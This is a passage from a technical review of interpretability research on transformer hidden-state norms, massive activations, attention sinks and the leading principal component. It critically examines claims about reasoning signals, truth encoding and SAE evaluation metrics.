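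Hidden states can also lie in a thin shell because they share a large component. Suppose every hidden state has a component of length 100 in the same direction, plus a perpendicular part that is 5 units long for some inputs and 15 for others. The norms are then 100.1 and 101.1. The perpendicular part contains everything that distinguishes the inputs, and it is three times as long for the second group, but the norm is only 1% larger.

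The norm can still carry information when hidden states lie in a thin shell. If norms at some layer have a spread of 1% within each of two groups of prompts, a gap of 4% between the groups would be easy to detect. Guda writes that the functions a hidden state serves cannot be separated by magnitude, which is a stronger claim than a small overall spread can support. The claim is still a useful reminder that differences in norm can be small relative to the total length, and that a plot can exaggerate them if its vertical axis covers only a few percent of that length.

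### The case for a reasoning signal

Zhang and colleagues make the most developed case that norms carry content. They propose that the norm of a hidden state measures how intensively a model is reasoning, and support this with a theorem, correlations, an intervention and three methods for improving performance.

The researchers' main models, the Qwen3 family, can answer a question either with written intermediate steps (a thinking response) or directly (a non-thinking response). They trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for each layer on hidden states from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic and professional questions. For each SAE feature, they subtracted its average activation over the tokens of the non-thinking responses from its average over the tokens of the thinking ones. They call the features with the largest differences reasoning features.

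In Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, the average activation of the top five reasoning features stays low through most of the network, then rises steeply in about the last quarter of the layers. The average hidden-state norm in thinking responses follows much the same pattern. Norms are also higher in thinking responses than in non-thinking responses at the same layer, for example at layer 34 of Qwen3-8B.

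The theorem is meant to explain why the two go together. Its main version rests on four assumptions, which the authors checked in the last quarter of the layers of Qwen3-4B and Llama3-8B:

1. The SAE's feature directions are nearly at right angles to one another. The average cosine between two of them was 0.017.
2. The SAE rebuilds hidden states accurately. The average error was 8.7%, and the cosine between original and rebuilt states was above 0.98.
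3. The average thinking state equals a base component plus a reasoning component, while the average non-thinking state equals the base component plus negligible noise. The two components are nearly at right angles. Their measured cosine was 0.057, with lengths of about 186 for the base and 117 for reasoning.
4. The SAE's features divide into a base set and a reasoning set with little overlap. A weighted sum of 668 reasoning features had a cosine of 0.95 with the reasoning component, against 0.14 for the base features.

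Write $\bar h_{\text{think}}$ and $\bar h_{\text{non}}$ for the two averages, $\Delta$ for the difference between their squared norms, and $S$ for the total increase in the activation of reasoning features. The theorem states that

$$c_1\sqrt{\Delta - \epsilon} \;\le\; S \;\le\; c_2\sqrt{\Delta + \epsilon}, \qquad \Delta = \|\bar h_{\text{think}}\|_2^2 - \|\bar h_{\text{non}}\|_2^2,$$

where $\epsilon$ is an allowance for errors and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. The proof is close to Pythagoras's theorem. If the reasoning component is at right angles to the base, $\Delta$ is roughly its squared length. If the features are at right angles too, that squared length is roughly the sum of the squared feature strengths. The last step goes from the sum of squares to the plain sum. For $n$ numbers that are all zero or positive, the plain sum is at least the square root of the sum of squares and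 at most $\sqrt n$ times as large.

The result follows mainly from the third assumption, because if the thinking average is the non-thinking average plus a component at right angles to it, the thinking average must be longer. This would be true whether or not the added component represents reasoning. A perpendicular component for mathematical notation, first-person phrasing or being far into a long response would give the same result. The measured cosine shows that the difference between the two averages is nearly at right angles to the non-thinking average, but it doesn't show what that difference consists of. The assumption is also less accurate early in the network, since the cosine at layer 5 was much higher, at 0.31.

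The bounds are also loose. The final step of the proof uses the square root of the number of reasoning features, $\sqrt{668} \approx 26$, so a given $\Delta$ is compatible with values of $S$ that differ by a factor of 26. The error term $\epsilon$ may also be too large. If the base component is the non-thinking average, the reported lengths and cosine imply that the thinking average has a length of about 225 and that $\Delta$ is about 16,100. If the 8.7% error is a share of each vector's length, the reconstruction terms in the paper's formula for $\epsilon$ come to about 16,800. $\Delta - \epsilon$ is then negative, which makes the lower bound uninformative. This is a worst case, and the real errors may largely cancel, but the theorem's simple form requires $\epsilon$ to be much smaller than $\Delta$.

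The theorem concerns the norm of an average hidden state, whereas the paper's curves show the average of many hidden states' norms, which also depends on how varied the hidden states are. If thinking responses cover more topics and so have more varied hidden states, the average of their norms could be higher even if the norm of their average is lower.

#### Correlation across layers

For four models, Zhang and colleagues report Spearman correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 between the norm and the activation of reasoning features, computed across all layers without adjusting for depth. A Spearman correlation compares rank orders, so it equals 1 for any two quantities that both increase at every layer, even if they are otherwise unrelated. The norm tends to rise with depth for the reasons given earlier, and the activation of reasoning features rises with depth too, so the layer number might correlate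 with that activation as strongly as the norm does.

The comparison with other measures doesn't settle this. One alternative was the entropy, or uncertainty, of the prediction a model would make if it stopped at a given layer. Its correlations with the reasoning features ranged from −0.62 to −0.72. The paper describes the alternatives as weaker and less stable, but these correlations are fairly consistent, and one would expect entropy to fall with depth as the prediction forms.

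Part of the link may be arithmetic. An SAE computes its features by applying a linear function to the hidden state and setting negative values to zero, so doubling the hidden state doubles every feature, apart from the effect of bias terms. The paper's layer-by-layer curves partly correct for this, because they divide the activation of the reasoning features in thinking responses by their activation in non-thinking ones at the same layer. This cancels growth in the norm that both conditions share, but not growth specific to thinking responses, whatever its cause.

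Some of the evidence is harder to explain by depth. When the analysis was repeated on two Llama models trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning features separated from the non-thinking baseline only in the final few layers, and the norm also rose late. A general tendency for the norm to increase with depth wouldn't by itself explain why the separation and the rise in norm shift together from one model family to another. The comparison of thinking with non-thinking responses at a single layer holds depth constant.

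One of the reported robustness checks varied the size, sparsity and training of the SAE, and the late rise in the norm stayed the same. This is weak evidence that the rise is robust, because the norm is computed from the hidden state without the SAE, so changing the SAE could not have affected it.

#### Different responses, different tokens

The comparison at a single layer also has a weakness, because the two conditions share only the question and the text of the responses differs. A thinking response is usually longer, has more connectives and hesitations, and reaches later positions in the sequence. The paper notes that the individual tokens do not line up, and argues that averaging over a whole response filters out differences in wording. Averaging reduces random variation, but it preserves systematic differences, such as a higher proportion of the word "so".

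A more controlled test would use the same tokens under both instructions, or compare the same word at similar positions in both kinds of response. If the hidden state for "so" had a larger norm when the word introduced a deduction than when it meant "very", that would be better evidence than a difference between whole responses.

The paper offers a second signal that does not come from the thinking/non-thinking contrast. Across the last quarter of layers, the norm correlated with the entropy of the model's final output, with coefficients of 0.52 to 0.67. High entropy means that several continuations are plausible, and earlier research had associated high-entropy tokens with turning points in reasoning. But entropy can also be high just because the next word is hard to guess, as it often is after "and".

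The paper suggests that training causes this, an explanation borrowed from work on image classifiers. A classifier can become more confident in the right answer by lengthening its final vector, so training lengthens the vectors of familiar images. The paper argues that training similarly pushes language models to lengthen the hidden states of tokens that are hard to learn, including those that matter for reasoning. The analogy leaves out the final normalisation layer. In a language model with RMSNorm, lengthening the last hidden state without changing its direction doesn't change the output, so the gradient of the loss has no component along that hidden state. Training could still lengthen it indirectly, but not because a longer vector makes the model more confident.

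#### Suppressing high-norm tokens

To test whether high-norm states matter, Zhang and colleagues multiplied them by 0.1 in the last quarter of the layers while the model was answering. As a control, they did the same to the states of an equal share of randomly chosen tokens. The table shows accuracy in percent with 1% of tokens scaled in each of these layers. AIME is a mathematics competition, GSM8K is a set of school-level word problems, and GPQA tests scientific knowledge and reasoning. Llama-8B is the smaller of the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

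| Model | Benchmark | No suppression | Random tokens | High-norm tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | AIME | 66.3 | 43.3 | 30.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | GSM8K | 96.1 | 90.3 | 86.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | GPQA | 58.8 | 46.8 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | MMLU-Pro | 73.6 | 60.2 | 50.9 |
| Llama-8B | AIME | 36.7 | 23.3 | 18.3 |
| Llama-8B | GSM8K | 88.3 | 86.1 | 84.9 |
| Llama-8B | GPQA | 50.5 | 48.6 | 47.6 |
| Llama-8B | MMLU-Pro | 59.3 | 58.0 | 56.8 |

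Suppressing high-norm tokens did more damage in every row. The extra damage was severe for Qwen3-14B on GPQA and slight for Llama-8B on every benchmark except AIME. The authors think their interventions had less effect in Llama because its reasoning features emerge later.

The word "suppression" can mislead here, because multiplying a hidden state by 0.1 keeps its content but gives everything the following blocks add ten times the usual relative weight. If those blocks add similar amounts to every token, this disturbs a high-norm hidden state less than a low-norm one, because its norm is still larger after the reduction. The greater damage from suppressing high-norm tokens is therefore more surprising, and suggests that those tokens are important in some way.

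It is less clear whether high-norm tokens are important for reasoning in particular. In the paper's worked example, a model had to find how much money three friends shared. When 271 of 2,048 tokens were suppressed at random, the output contained many stray characters in several languages but still reached the right answer, $120. When 91 high-norm tokens were suppressed, the output broke down into fragments and repeated symbols. The model could no longer produce coherent text, which would harm any writing task, including those that require no reasoning. If the high-norm tokens included attention sinks, the damage might be unrelated to the content of the argument. A control that matched the suppressed tokens for word and position, or a test on text that requires no reasoning, would help to distinguish a specific effect on reasoning from a general failure to produce text.

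#### Gains from using the norm

The strongest evidence comes from three methods that use norms in a trained model without further training. The first runs a hidden state through the same layer again when its norm is unusually high. The second adds an earlier high-norm hidden state to the current one. The third generates several responses and picks the one with the highest norm-based score. Across seven models, Zhang and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 4.51%, and 9.13% on hard tasks such as AIME.

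With the first method, Qwen3-4B went from 60% to 70% on the 2024 AIME, which corresponds to three of the 30 problems. The reported scores are averages over eight runs, with a standard deviation below 5% on AIME. On GSM8K, the larger models already scored about 96%, so they had almost no room to improve.

Several comparisons suggest that the norm is useful for choosing where to intervene. On the same AIME problems, replacing the adaptive threshold with a fixed one reduced the first method's score from 70% to 23%. Steering guided by the norm reached 66.7%, compared with 65.0% for steering guided by SAE features and 56.7% for versions based on entropy or token probabilities. Running the layer again at the same number of randomly chosen tokens would show how much of the gain comes from the extra computation, but these comparisons don't include that test.

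The second method is hard to interpret because the paper describes it in two ways. In the main text, the method adds an earlier hidden state when the norm peaks, but in the pseudocode it does so after a run of low norms. These conditions are nearly opposite, so a gain would support a different explanation depending on which one was used. The method also chooses the stored state closest in direction to the current one. To the extent that the two are aligned, adding the stored state only lengthens the current one, and the next normalisation layer cancels that change.

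The main text defines the third method's score as a sum of norms over all tokens, so a longer response will tend to score higher even if its hidden states don't have larger norms. However, a version that divides by the number of tokens did about as well as the sum. Both got 66.7% on the 2024 AIME problems, and on MMLU-Pro the divided version got 71.4% and the sum got 72.1%. Length alone therefore probably doesn't explain the improvement.

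Length does affect the paper's comparison of benchmarks. The total norm per response was two to three times as high for AIME and GPQA as for the school-level problems, but this total is summed over tokens, and harder questions get longer answers. The ratio of the last layer's norm to the first layer's depends less directly on length, and it was also highest for AIME and GPQA. Sudden peaks in the norm were rare and large on the school-level mathematics problems, and frequent but smaller on knowledge questions. The paper concludes that the norm reflects a mixture of factors, including difficulty and subject.

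The methods also reduce performance on some tasks. On NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, the first method lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 28.8% to 25.2%. Scores also fell on PubMedQA, which asks medical questions about a given text. The paper suggests that the model overthinks questions that call for simple recall. This explanation fits the paper's view that the norm tracks the intensity of computation, but the results also show that raising the norm, or acting on its peaks, does not necessarily improve an answer.

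### False statements and longer hidden states

In a real language model, it is hard to tell why one hidden state has a larger norm than another. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) studies a model small enough to see its whole mechanism. In that model, the norm carries information about whether a statement is true, and the normalisation layer makes that information usable.

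False statements tend to cluster. In a corpus of news articles labeled for factuality, two events from the same article were both certainly false about twice as often as chance would predict (0.0009 against 0.00044). A model that detects one falsehood can therefore predict the following text better by assigning a higher probability to another.

The artificial data reproduce this in four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute. An example is "the capital city of France", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British". Either both attributes are true, or the data generator draws both at random. "True" means only that the attribute is the one that usually accompanies the subject in training. The model has a single attention layer that weights all earlier tokens equally, followed by a normalisation layer.

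Let $x$ be the first subject, $y$ the attribute that follows it, and $g(x)$ the correct attribute. Each token has an input direction $e$ and an output direction $u$, all at right angles to one another. After training, the attention layer adds a vector of roughly this form to the residual stream:

$$\zeta = \big(\alpha_2\, e_{g^{-1}(y)} - \alpha_1\, e_x\big) + \big(\beta_1\, u_{g(x)} - \beta_2\, u_y\big).$$

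The coefficients are all positive. The layer produces the expected attribute from the subject and subtracts the subject itself. It also produces the expected subject from the attribute and subtracts the attribute. These four terms cancel in pairs if the statement is true, because $y$ is then $g(x)$, and all four remain if it is false. The squared norm of $\zeta$ is therefore larger for a false statement by $2\alpha_1\alpha_2 + 2\beta_1\beta_2$. With every coefficient equal to 1, $\zeta$ has length 0 for a true statement and 2 for a false one.

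Before normalisation, a linear probe cannot separate true from false, because the leftover terms point in different directions for different subjects and attributes. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a linear separator exists at the attribute token only with normalisation. So in this model a plot of raw norms could show a distinction that a linear probe on the same vectors would miss.

Normalisation helps because it turns a difference in length into a difference in a single entry. Besides $\zeta$, the hidden state at the attribute token contains the token's own embedding and a position vector, each of length 1. Ignoring the averaging over positions, the hidden state has length $\sqrt2$ (about 1.41) after a true statement and $\sqrt6$ (about 2.45) after a false one. The position entry is 1 in both cases, but dividing by the length makes it 0.71 for true statements and 0.41 for false ones,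 so a threshold on that entry separates them.

A pre-norm block does not receive the length of the hidden state it reads, but it can recover that length if all hidden states share a component of fixed size. The size of this component after normalisation depends only on the original length, so any later block can read the length with a linear operation. A trained transformer could use any sufficiently constant component of its residual stream in this way.

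The model uses the difference to adjust its confidence in the second attribute. The hidden state is shorter after a true statement than after a false one, so dividing by its length gives larger scores for possible next tokens and a sharper prediction. Ravfogel and colleagues connect this to neurons in larger models that regulate confidence through the norm.

The direction of the hidden state matters as well as its length. According to their theorem on confidence, the correct second attribute scores higher than every alternative after a true statement, but after a false one it ties with the correct *first* attribute, which is still in the residual stream because nothing cancelled it. Rescaling the hidden state cannot create or break a tie, so the cancellation must also change its direction. Direction determines the order of the candidates, and length determines how far apart their scores are.

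This model is much simpler than a trained language model, where a token's hidden state contains much besides one subject and one attribute. The paper also reports experiments on versions with learned embeddings and up to three layers, and it finds that pretrained language models are sensitive to false context, as the hypothesis predicts. But false context could affect a model's predictions without increasing the norm of its hidden states, so this result is stronger evidence that models track truth than that the norm plays a role.

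Even in the toy setting, the effect depends on how the model is trained. With the attention weights fixed, truth detection emerged from training data with only true statements. When the model learned its attention weights from the same data, it soon attended only to the current token. The earlier subject and attribute then no longer reached the hidden state, and the model could not handle false sequences.

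## What the leading principal component contains

In the middle layers of many language models, PC1 explains over 90% of the variance of the hidden states. Most of that variance comes from a few tokens with massive activations, so a plot with PC1 as an axis may show little except which tokens those are. The main evidence comes from *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, by Nathan Delisle and Chenhao Tan, which measured PC1's share of the variance in ten models and tested what it predicts.

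### One early block writes the large entries

Researchers noticed oversized entries in hidden states before the term "massive activations" existed. Delisle and Tan recount that in 2021, Timkey and van Schijndel found that a few "rogue" dimensions dominate the cosine similarity between hidden states. Suppose two hidden states both have an entry of 50 in the same dimension, and their remaining entries form orthogonal vectors of length 20. Their cosine similarity is 0.86, even though they have only that one entry in common.

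Centred PCA doesn't have this problem, because subtracting the mean removes any entry that is the same in every hidden state. Massive activations remain after centring because they are huge at a few tokens and ordinary everywhere else. A common definition, from a 2024 paper by Sun and colleagues, requires an entry's magnitude to be above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. McClendon and colleagues point out that an absolute threshold such as 100 doesn't suit small models, which show the same pattern at lower values.

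The large entries appear suddenly, at one early layer. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies the MLP block that writes them in six models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The block is in the second layer of four models, the third layer of Ministral-3-3B and the fifth layer of QwQ-32B, which has 64 layers. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) finds that the large entries appear at layer 7 in Qwen3-4B. Blocks in the middle layers add too little to change these entries much.

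Mao and colleagues trace the jump to a single entry of the MLP block's input vector, and they call this entry the gating channel. In Llama-3.2-1B it is entry 894 of 2,048. In one test they gave the model five random tokens. At the first token, entry 894 was 8.8 after normalisation, while every other entry was below 2 in absolute value. At the other four tokens, entry 894 was between −0.8 and 1.0. Only the first token came out of the block with massive activations, which in this model can reach about 400.

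The next test used vectors of random numbers as the block's input. Moving a vector's largest number to entry 894 produced massive activations, but moving it to entry 0 or entry 1742 did not. These vectors did not come from text, so the response must be built into the block's weights.

The algebra shows why one entry can have such a large effect. The MLP blocks in these models have the form

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h)\odot W_{\text{up}}h\big).$$

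The function SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. Let one entry of $h$ have the value $x$, and hold the other entries fixed. As $x$ grows, $W_{\text{up}}h$ grows in proportion to it, and so does the SiLU term wherever the gate's weight for that entry is positive. Their product therefore grows with the square of $x$:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) \approx x^2 \sum_j \alpha_j\,\omega_j,$$

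where $\omega_j$ is column $j$ of $W_{\text{down}}$ scaled to length 1, and the coefficients $\alpha_j$ depend only on the weights. For entry 894, one of the 8,192 coefficients accounts for 99.98% of their summed squares. The output is then close to a multiple of a single column, and that column has a few entries far larger than the rest. In the other models, two or three columns with similar shapes share this role.

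The text can affect $x$, and so the size of the output, but has little effect on its direction. The formula describes very large values of $x$, and 8.8 is not very large, but the approximation still seems to hold reasonably well. Each column that Mao and colleagues identify has a cosine above 0.9, ignoring sign, with the block's actual average output at the first token.

Measurements of hidden states also show a nearly constant direction. Shi and colleagues compared the first token's hidden state across inputs from several tasks in Qwen3-4B. After layer 7, its norm was stable through the middle layers and its direction was nearly the same for every input. Qwen3-4B doesn't add a start marker, so the first token was ordinary text and a shared embedding could not explain the similarity.

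The coordinates that hold the large entries are specific to a training run. McClendon and colleagues found that the three largest coordinates at the sink token stayed the same across ten unrelated passages. But three copies of Pythia-410m trained from different random seeds had none of their top three in common, so if coordinate 357 is the largest in one copy, we can't infer that it will be large in another. In the standard copy, the three largest stopped changing by about step 4,000 of 143,000.

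Single coordinates stand out, which is odd because Elhage and colleagues argue that the residual stream has no privileged basis. McClendon and colleagues cite later work by Elhage that attributes this to Adam, a training algorithm that rescales the gradient separately for each weight. They also cite Park and colleagues, who trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model with a different algorithm and found that it did not develop the usual outliers. A dominant PC1 may therefore result from how most models are trained rather than from the transformer design.

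### The link to attention sinks

Tokens with massive activations are usually also attention sinks. In each attention head, a token distributes a total weight of 1 over itself and the tokens before it. If none of them is relevant, it must still assign that weight, and the first token is the only one visible from every position.

A massive activation makes a token well suited to this role. After normalisation, its few large entries dominate the hidden state, so the attention block receives nearly the same vector in every text. The block computes a "key" from that vector and compares it with a "query" from each later token. Because the key barely changes, it gives queries something fixed to match when there is nothing better to attend to. McClendon and colleagues report that Sun and colleagues found that massive activations don't form in models with an explicit learned bias for this purpose.

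Mao and colleagues tested the link by overwriting the gating entry of the first token in Llama-3.2-1B, using ten sentences, and measuring the average share of attention that this token received in the next layer. The share was 0.89 at the entry's original value of 8.8 and about 0.46 at values of −7.5 or lower, where the massive activations disappeared. It could not have fallen to zero, because the first token can attend only to itself and the next few have few other tokens to attend to. If each token in a ten-token sequence spread its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it, the first token would receive an average share of 0.29.

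The same experiment shows that the sink also depends on entries of the first token's hidden state other than the gating entry. The share stayed near 0.89 for all values of the gating entry down to −2.5, a range that includes the values Mao and colleagues saw at ordinary tokens. Setting the entry to an ordinary level therefore did not weaken the sink.

Two other findings suggest that sinks don't depend entirely on massive activations. Shi and colleagues saw a sink in layer 7's attention, which runs before the MLP block that writes the massive activation. They suggest that the first token's hidden state had a fairly fixed direction by then. McClendon and colleagues describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which a change to the attention block suppressed massive activations but left the sinks in place.

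### How a few tokens capture PC1

A simple example shows how rare tokens can determine PC1. Suppose one token in 100 is a sink, and every sink lies 3,000 units from the average ordinary hidden state, in the same direction. Suppose also that ordinary hidden states have a total variance of 4,000, spread over 768 dimensions. These round numbers are close to what Delisle and Tan's measurements of GPT-2 imply.

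1. The sinks pull the overall mean 30 units towards themselves. Along the sink direction, the sinks are now 2,970 units above the mean and ordinary tokens average 30 units below it.
2. The variance due to this gap is 0.01 × 2,970² + 0.99 × 30², or 89,100. The few sinks account for about 99% of it.
3. Ordinary variation adds only about 4,000 in total, so no other direction can compete. PC1 points along the sink direction and explains about 96% of the variance.
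4. If ordinary variation is spread evenly over the dimensions, ordinary tokens typically differ by only a few units along PC1. On an axis 3,000 units long, they look like a single point.

Sinks from different texts point in the same direction, so a single component can capture most of their variance. If they pointed in ten directions at right angles to one another, their variance would be split among about ten components.

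The share also depends on how often sinks occur, and therefore on the length of the passages. With one sink in 1,000 tokens, PC1's share in the example drops to about 69%. Delisle and Tan measured the same effect at layer 6 of Pythia-160M, where PC1 explained 88% of the variance in passages of 128 tokens, 67% in passages of 512, and 33% when they joined texts into passages of 2,049. Cutting the same text into longer passages could therefore greatly reduce the explained variance.

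### PC1's share in trained and untrained models

Delisle and Tan wanted to know whether massive activations distort the usual ways of evaluating SAEs. They recorded the residual stream at the middle layer of ten models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text in passages of up to 128 tokens. They centred the hidden states and computed PC1 from the first 50,000. PC1 explained about 70% of the variance in Gemma-2-9B, 78% in Gemma-2-2B, 97% in GPT-2 and 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

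The measurement was repeated for Pythia-160M at every layer and on three untrained copies with random weights. The table gives the explained variance in percent, with layers numbered from 0.

| Layer | PC1, trained | PC2, trained | PC1, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 5.0 | 4.4 | 4.5–4.9 |
| 0 | 9.8 | 4.2 | 4.4–4.6 |
| 1 | 21.0 | 4.7 | 4.2–4.9 |
| 2 | 59.4 | 2.5 | 3.9–5.0 |
| 3 | 92.7 | 0.8 | 3.8–4.9 |
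| 6 | 92.4 | 0.7 | 3.8–4.4 |
| 9 | 78.1 | 2.0 | 4.1–4.6 |
| 10 | 45.4 | 8.0 | 4.0–4.5 |
| 11 | 64.0 | 1.9 | 4.1–4.4 |

The untrained copies have the same architecture and are given the same text, but their PC1 never explains much more than 5% of the variance, so the dominance of PC1 in the trained models must come from training. The steep rise by layer 3 fits the finding that an early block produces the massive activations.

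PC1 can lose its dominance by the end of the network. In Pythia-1.4B, it explains 93% to 94% of the variance at layers 3 and 12 but only 11% at the last layer. The first axis of a PCA plot may therefore mean quite different things at different layers of the same model.

### What PC1 predicts

In Pythia-1.4B, the correlation between PC1 and the norm was about 0.9998 (ignoring sign) over 65,535 hidden states from the middle layer. This does not mean that PC1 tracks small differences in norm among ordinary tokens. If 1% of tokens have norms near 3,000 and the rest have norms near 100, any coordinate that separates the two groups will correlate almost perfectly with the norm. Leaving out the first position in each passage lowered the correlation only to 0.9996, but Pythia also has high-norm tokens at other positions. Computing the correlation among ordinary tokens alone would be more informative.

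#### Topic and sentiment

To test for content, Delisle and Tan trained linear probes on four tasks: the sentiment of film reviews, the sentiment of product reviews, the topic of news articles and the emotion in short messages. For each text, they averaged the hidden states of up to 64 tokens. Across eight models, probes trained on the full average reached a mean accuracy of 79% to 86%, while probes trained on only the PC1 coordinate reached 38% to 40%.

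The tasks have two, two, four and six classes, so guessing at random would average about 35% accuracy. Always choosing the most common class could do slightly better if the classes differ in size. PC1 alone is therefore close to useless for these tasks. The little it adds may come from text length, because averaging a single sink over a longer text gives a smaller PC1 coordinate.

Removing PC1 from the full hidden states changed the probes' accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points in every model. The probes therefore did not need PC1, but this is weaker evidence that PC1 lacks the information they use, because other directions may also contain it.

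#### Entropy, position and other quantities

Delisle and Tan also used linear regression to predict five quantities at each token: the entropy of the next-token prediction, the surprisal of the actual next token (higher when the model's predicted probability for it was lower), the current token's frequency, its position, and how much it attends to the first token in the next layer. The table shows the range across eight models of $R^2$, the share of variation that a regression accounts for on new articles.

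| Quantity | PC1 only | Norm only | State without PC1 | Full state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.02–0.06 | 0.02–0.06 | 0.60–0.78 | 0.62–0.76 |
| Surprisal | 0.02–0.32 | 0.02–0.32 | 0.19–0.34 | 0.20–0.55 |
| Token frequency (log) | 0.00–0.01 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.92–0.94 | 0.92–0.95 |
| Position (log) | 0.17–0.26 | 0.17–0.26 | 0.68–0.95 | 0.92–0.99 |
| Attention to first token | 0.00–0.13 | 0.00–0.17 | 0.21–0.94 | 0.19–0.94 |

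PC1 and the norm predict entropy very poorly, although the full hidden state predicts it well. The full state has thousands of dimensions, so it is fairer to compare PC1 with other single directions. In five of the eight models, PC1 predicted entropy better than at least 95% of random directions at right angles to it. PC1 therefore contains far less information about entropy than its share of the variance might suggest, but it is not unusually uninformative for a single direction.

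PC1 contains some information about position, presumably because it separates the first token from the others. This probably also explains the high surprisal score in Llama-3.1-8B, where PC1 alone reaches an $R^2$ of 0.32 and removing it lowers the full state's score from 0.55 to 0.19. Llama's first token is a start marker, and the word after it is hard to predict because the model has no context yet. A coordinate that identifies the start marker therefore helps to predict surprisal. The two Gemma models also use a start marker, and PC1 has its next-highest scores in them, at 0.15 and 0.19.

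Linear regression may understate what PC1 contains about ordinary tokens. In Pythia-1.4B, PC1 has an $R^2$ of only 0.002 for token frequency, but the Spearman (rank) correlation between frequency and a token's distance from the mean along PC1 is about 0.54. A few extreme values largely determine the slope of the regression line, so it fits the small differences among the remaining tokens badly. Ranks limit the influence of those extremes. The PC1 coordinate of an ordinary token therefore seems to vary with the token's frequency, but you can't see this variation on a plot that includes the sinks.

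### What a high explained variance can hide

A dominant PC1 also makes explained variance a misleading score. Suppose a method reconstructs hidden states approximately, as an SAE does. Let $w_1$ be PC1's share of the variance, and let $U$ stand for the fraction of variance that the method leaves unexplained. Errors along PC1 and errors in all other directions are at right angles, so their squares add up:

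$$U_{\text{total}} = w_1\,U_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w_1)\,U_{\text{rest}}.$$

PC1 is easy to reconstruct because most of its variance comes from a few large and nearly constant vectors. If $U_{\text{PC1}}$ is close to zero, then

$$U_{\text{rest}} \approx \frac{U_{\text{total}}}{1-w_1}.$$

In Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1 accounts for 99.888% of the variance, which leaves 0.112% for all other directions. Delisle and Tan's SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance. They missed 0.037%, which is about a third of the variance outside PC1 (0.037 / 0.112 ≈ 0.33). A method that stored only the PC1 coordinate would score 99.89% while losing all differences between hidden states in every other direction.

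The overall score can also reverse the order of models. All figures in this table are percentages.

| Model | PC1's share | Unexplained, total | Unexplained, outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9 | 0.04 | 33.0 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9 | 0.44 | 14.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7 | 0.83 | 25.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3 | 6.67 | 21.7 |

The SAEs for Qwen are by far the best of the four by the total, and those for Gemma are by far the worst. But Qwen's are the worst when PC1 is excluded.

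The same arithmetic applies to scatter plots of PC1 and PC2. At layer 3 of Pythia-160M, the two components together explain 93.5% of the variance, but PC2 contributes only 0.8 of the 7.3 percentage points that PC1 leaves over. The plot therefore shows just 11% of the variation outside PC1. Adding a few more components would not help much, since the next 64 components after PC1 still left between 34% and 74% of the remaining variance unexplained in the nine models Delisle and Tan tested.

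They call the variance outside PC1 "content variance", but the regressions show that it also reflects position and word frequency. A method that reconstructs this variance well may not capture the information the model uses.

### Preprocessing choices

Researchers can stop sinks from dominating PCA in several ways, each of which discards different information. Delisle and Tan measured the effects shown in the table.

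| Step | Effect on PC1's share | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the first token | 97% to 4% in GPT-2; 99.9% to 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B | One position in every passage |
| Filter by norm | 99.1% to 2.5% in Qwen3-8B, layer 18 | All high-norm tokens, at any position |
| Scale to unit length | About 91% to 3% in GPT-2, layer 8 | The norm of every hidden state |
| Whiten | Makes all components equal | The original distances and the ranking of components |
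| Remove PC1 | Reduces it to zero | One coordinate of every hidden state |

#### Dropping or filtering tokens

Dropping the first token works only if all the sinks are at that position. In the Pythia-1.4B samples, about 2.9% of tokens had high norms but only about 1.3% were first tokens, so more than half of the high-norm tokens must have been at other positions. Dropping the first token lowered PC1's share in that model only from 96% to 92%.

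PC1's share of the variance can also depend on the start marker. In Llama-3.1-8B, dropping the first token reduces the share from 97% to 3% if the marker is present, but only from 98% to 91% if it is missing, which suggests that other tokens develop massive activations without the marker. In Gemma-2-2B, by contrast, PC1's share is only 9% when the marker is missing. Recomputing the explained variance after dropping the token is therefore safer than assuming that the sinks are gone.

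Filtering by norm finds sinks at any position, but it requires a cutoff. At layers 7 and 18 of Qwen3-8B, Delisle and Tan got identical results with cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm, each of which removed 0.8% of the tokens. The exact cutoff doesn't matter there because the largest norms are far above the rest. At layer 30 the gap is smaller, so the choice matters. A cutoff of 5 times the median reduced PC1's share from 75% to 8%, while a cutoff of 20 times removed no tokens.

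A method fitted only to filtered data may fail badly on the tokens that were filtered out. When Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on filtered GPT-2 states, the SAEs did slightly better than standard ones on ordinary tokens. But over all tokens, their squared error was 3.5 times the total variance, which is worse than always guessing the mean. Fitting a plot's axes without sinks and then projecting the sinks onto them would be the equivalent mistake.

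#### Rescaling the data

Scaling every state to unit length keeps all the tokens. The GPT-2 figures in the table are estimates from an SAE that OpenAI trained on rescaled hidden states. Its error outside PC1 is 10.9 times its total error in the original units and 1.03 times after rescaling, and the formula above converts these ratios into shares of about 91% and 3%. Sinks lose their influence because two vectors of length 1 can be at most 2 units apart, though sinks may still form a tight, separate cluster on the plot. Scaling also erases any real information in the norm, such as the possible reasoning signal that Zhang and colleagues describe.

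Whitening leaves no leading component, so it is more useful for preparing data for another method than for a PCA plot. Delisle and Tan used a milder version, which adds a small constant to each variance to avoid greatly amplifying directions with almost no variation. In Qwen-2.5-7B, this reduced the SAE's error outside PC1 by 39% but multiplied the total error by 2.4. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much the researcher cares about reconstructing the sinks precisely.

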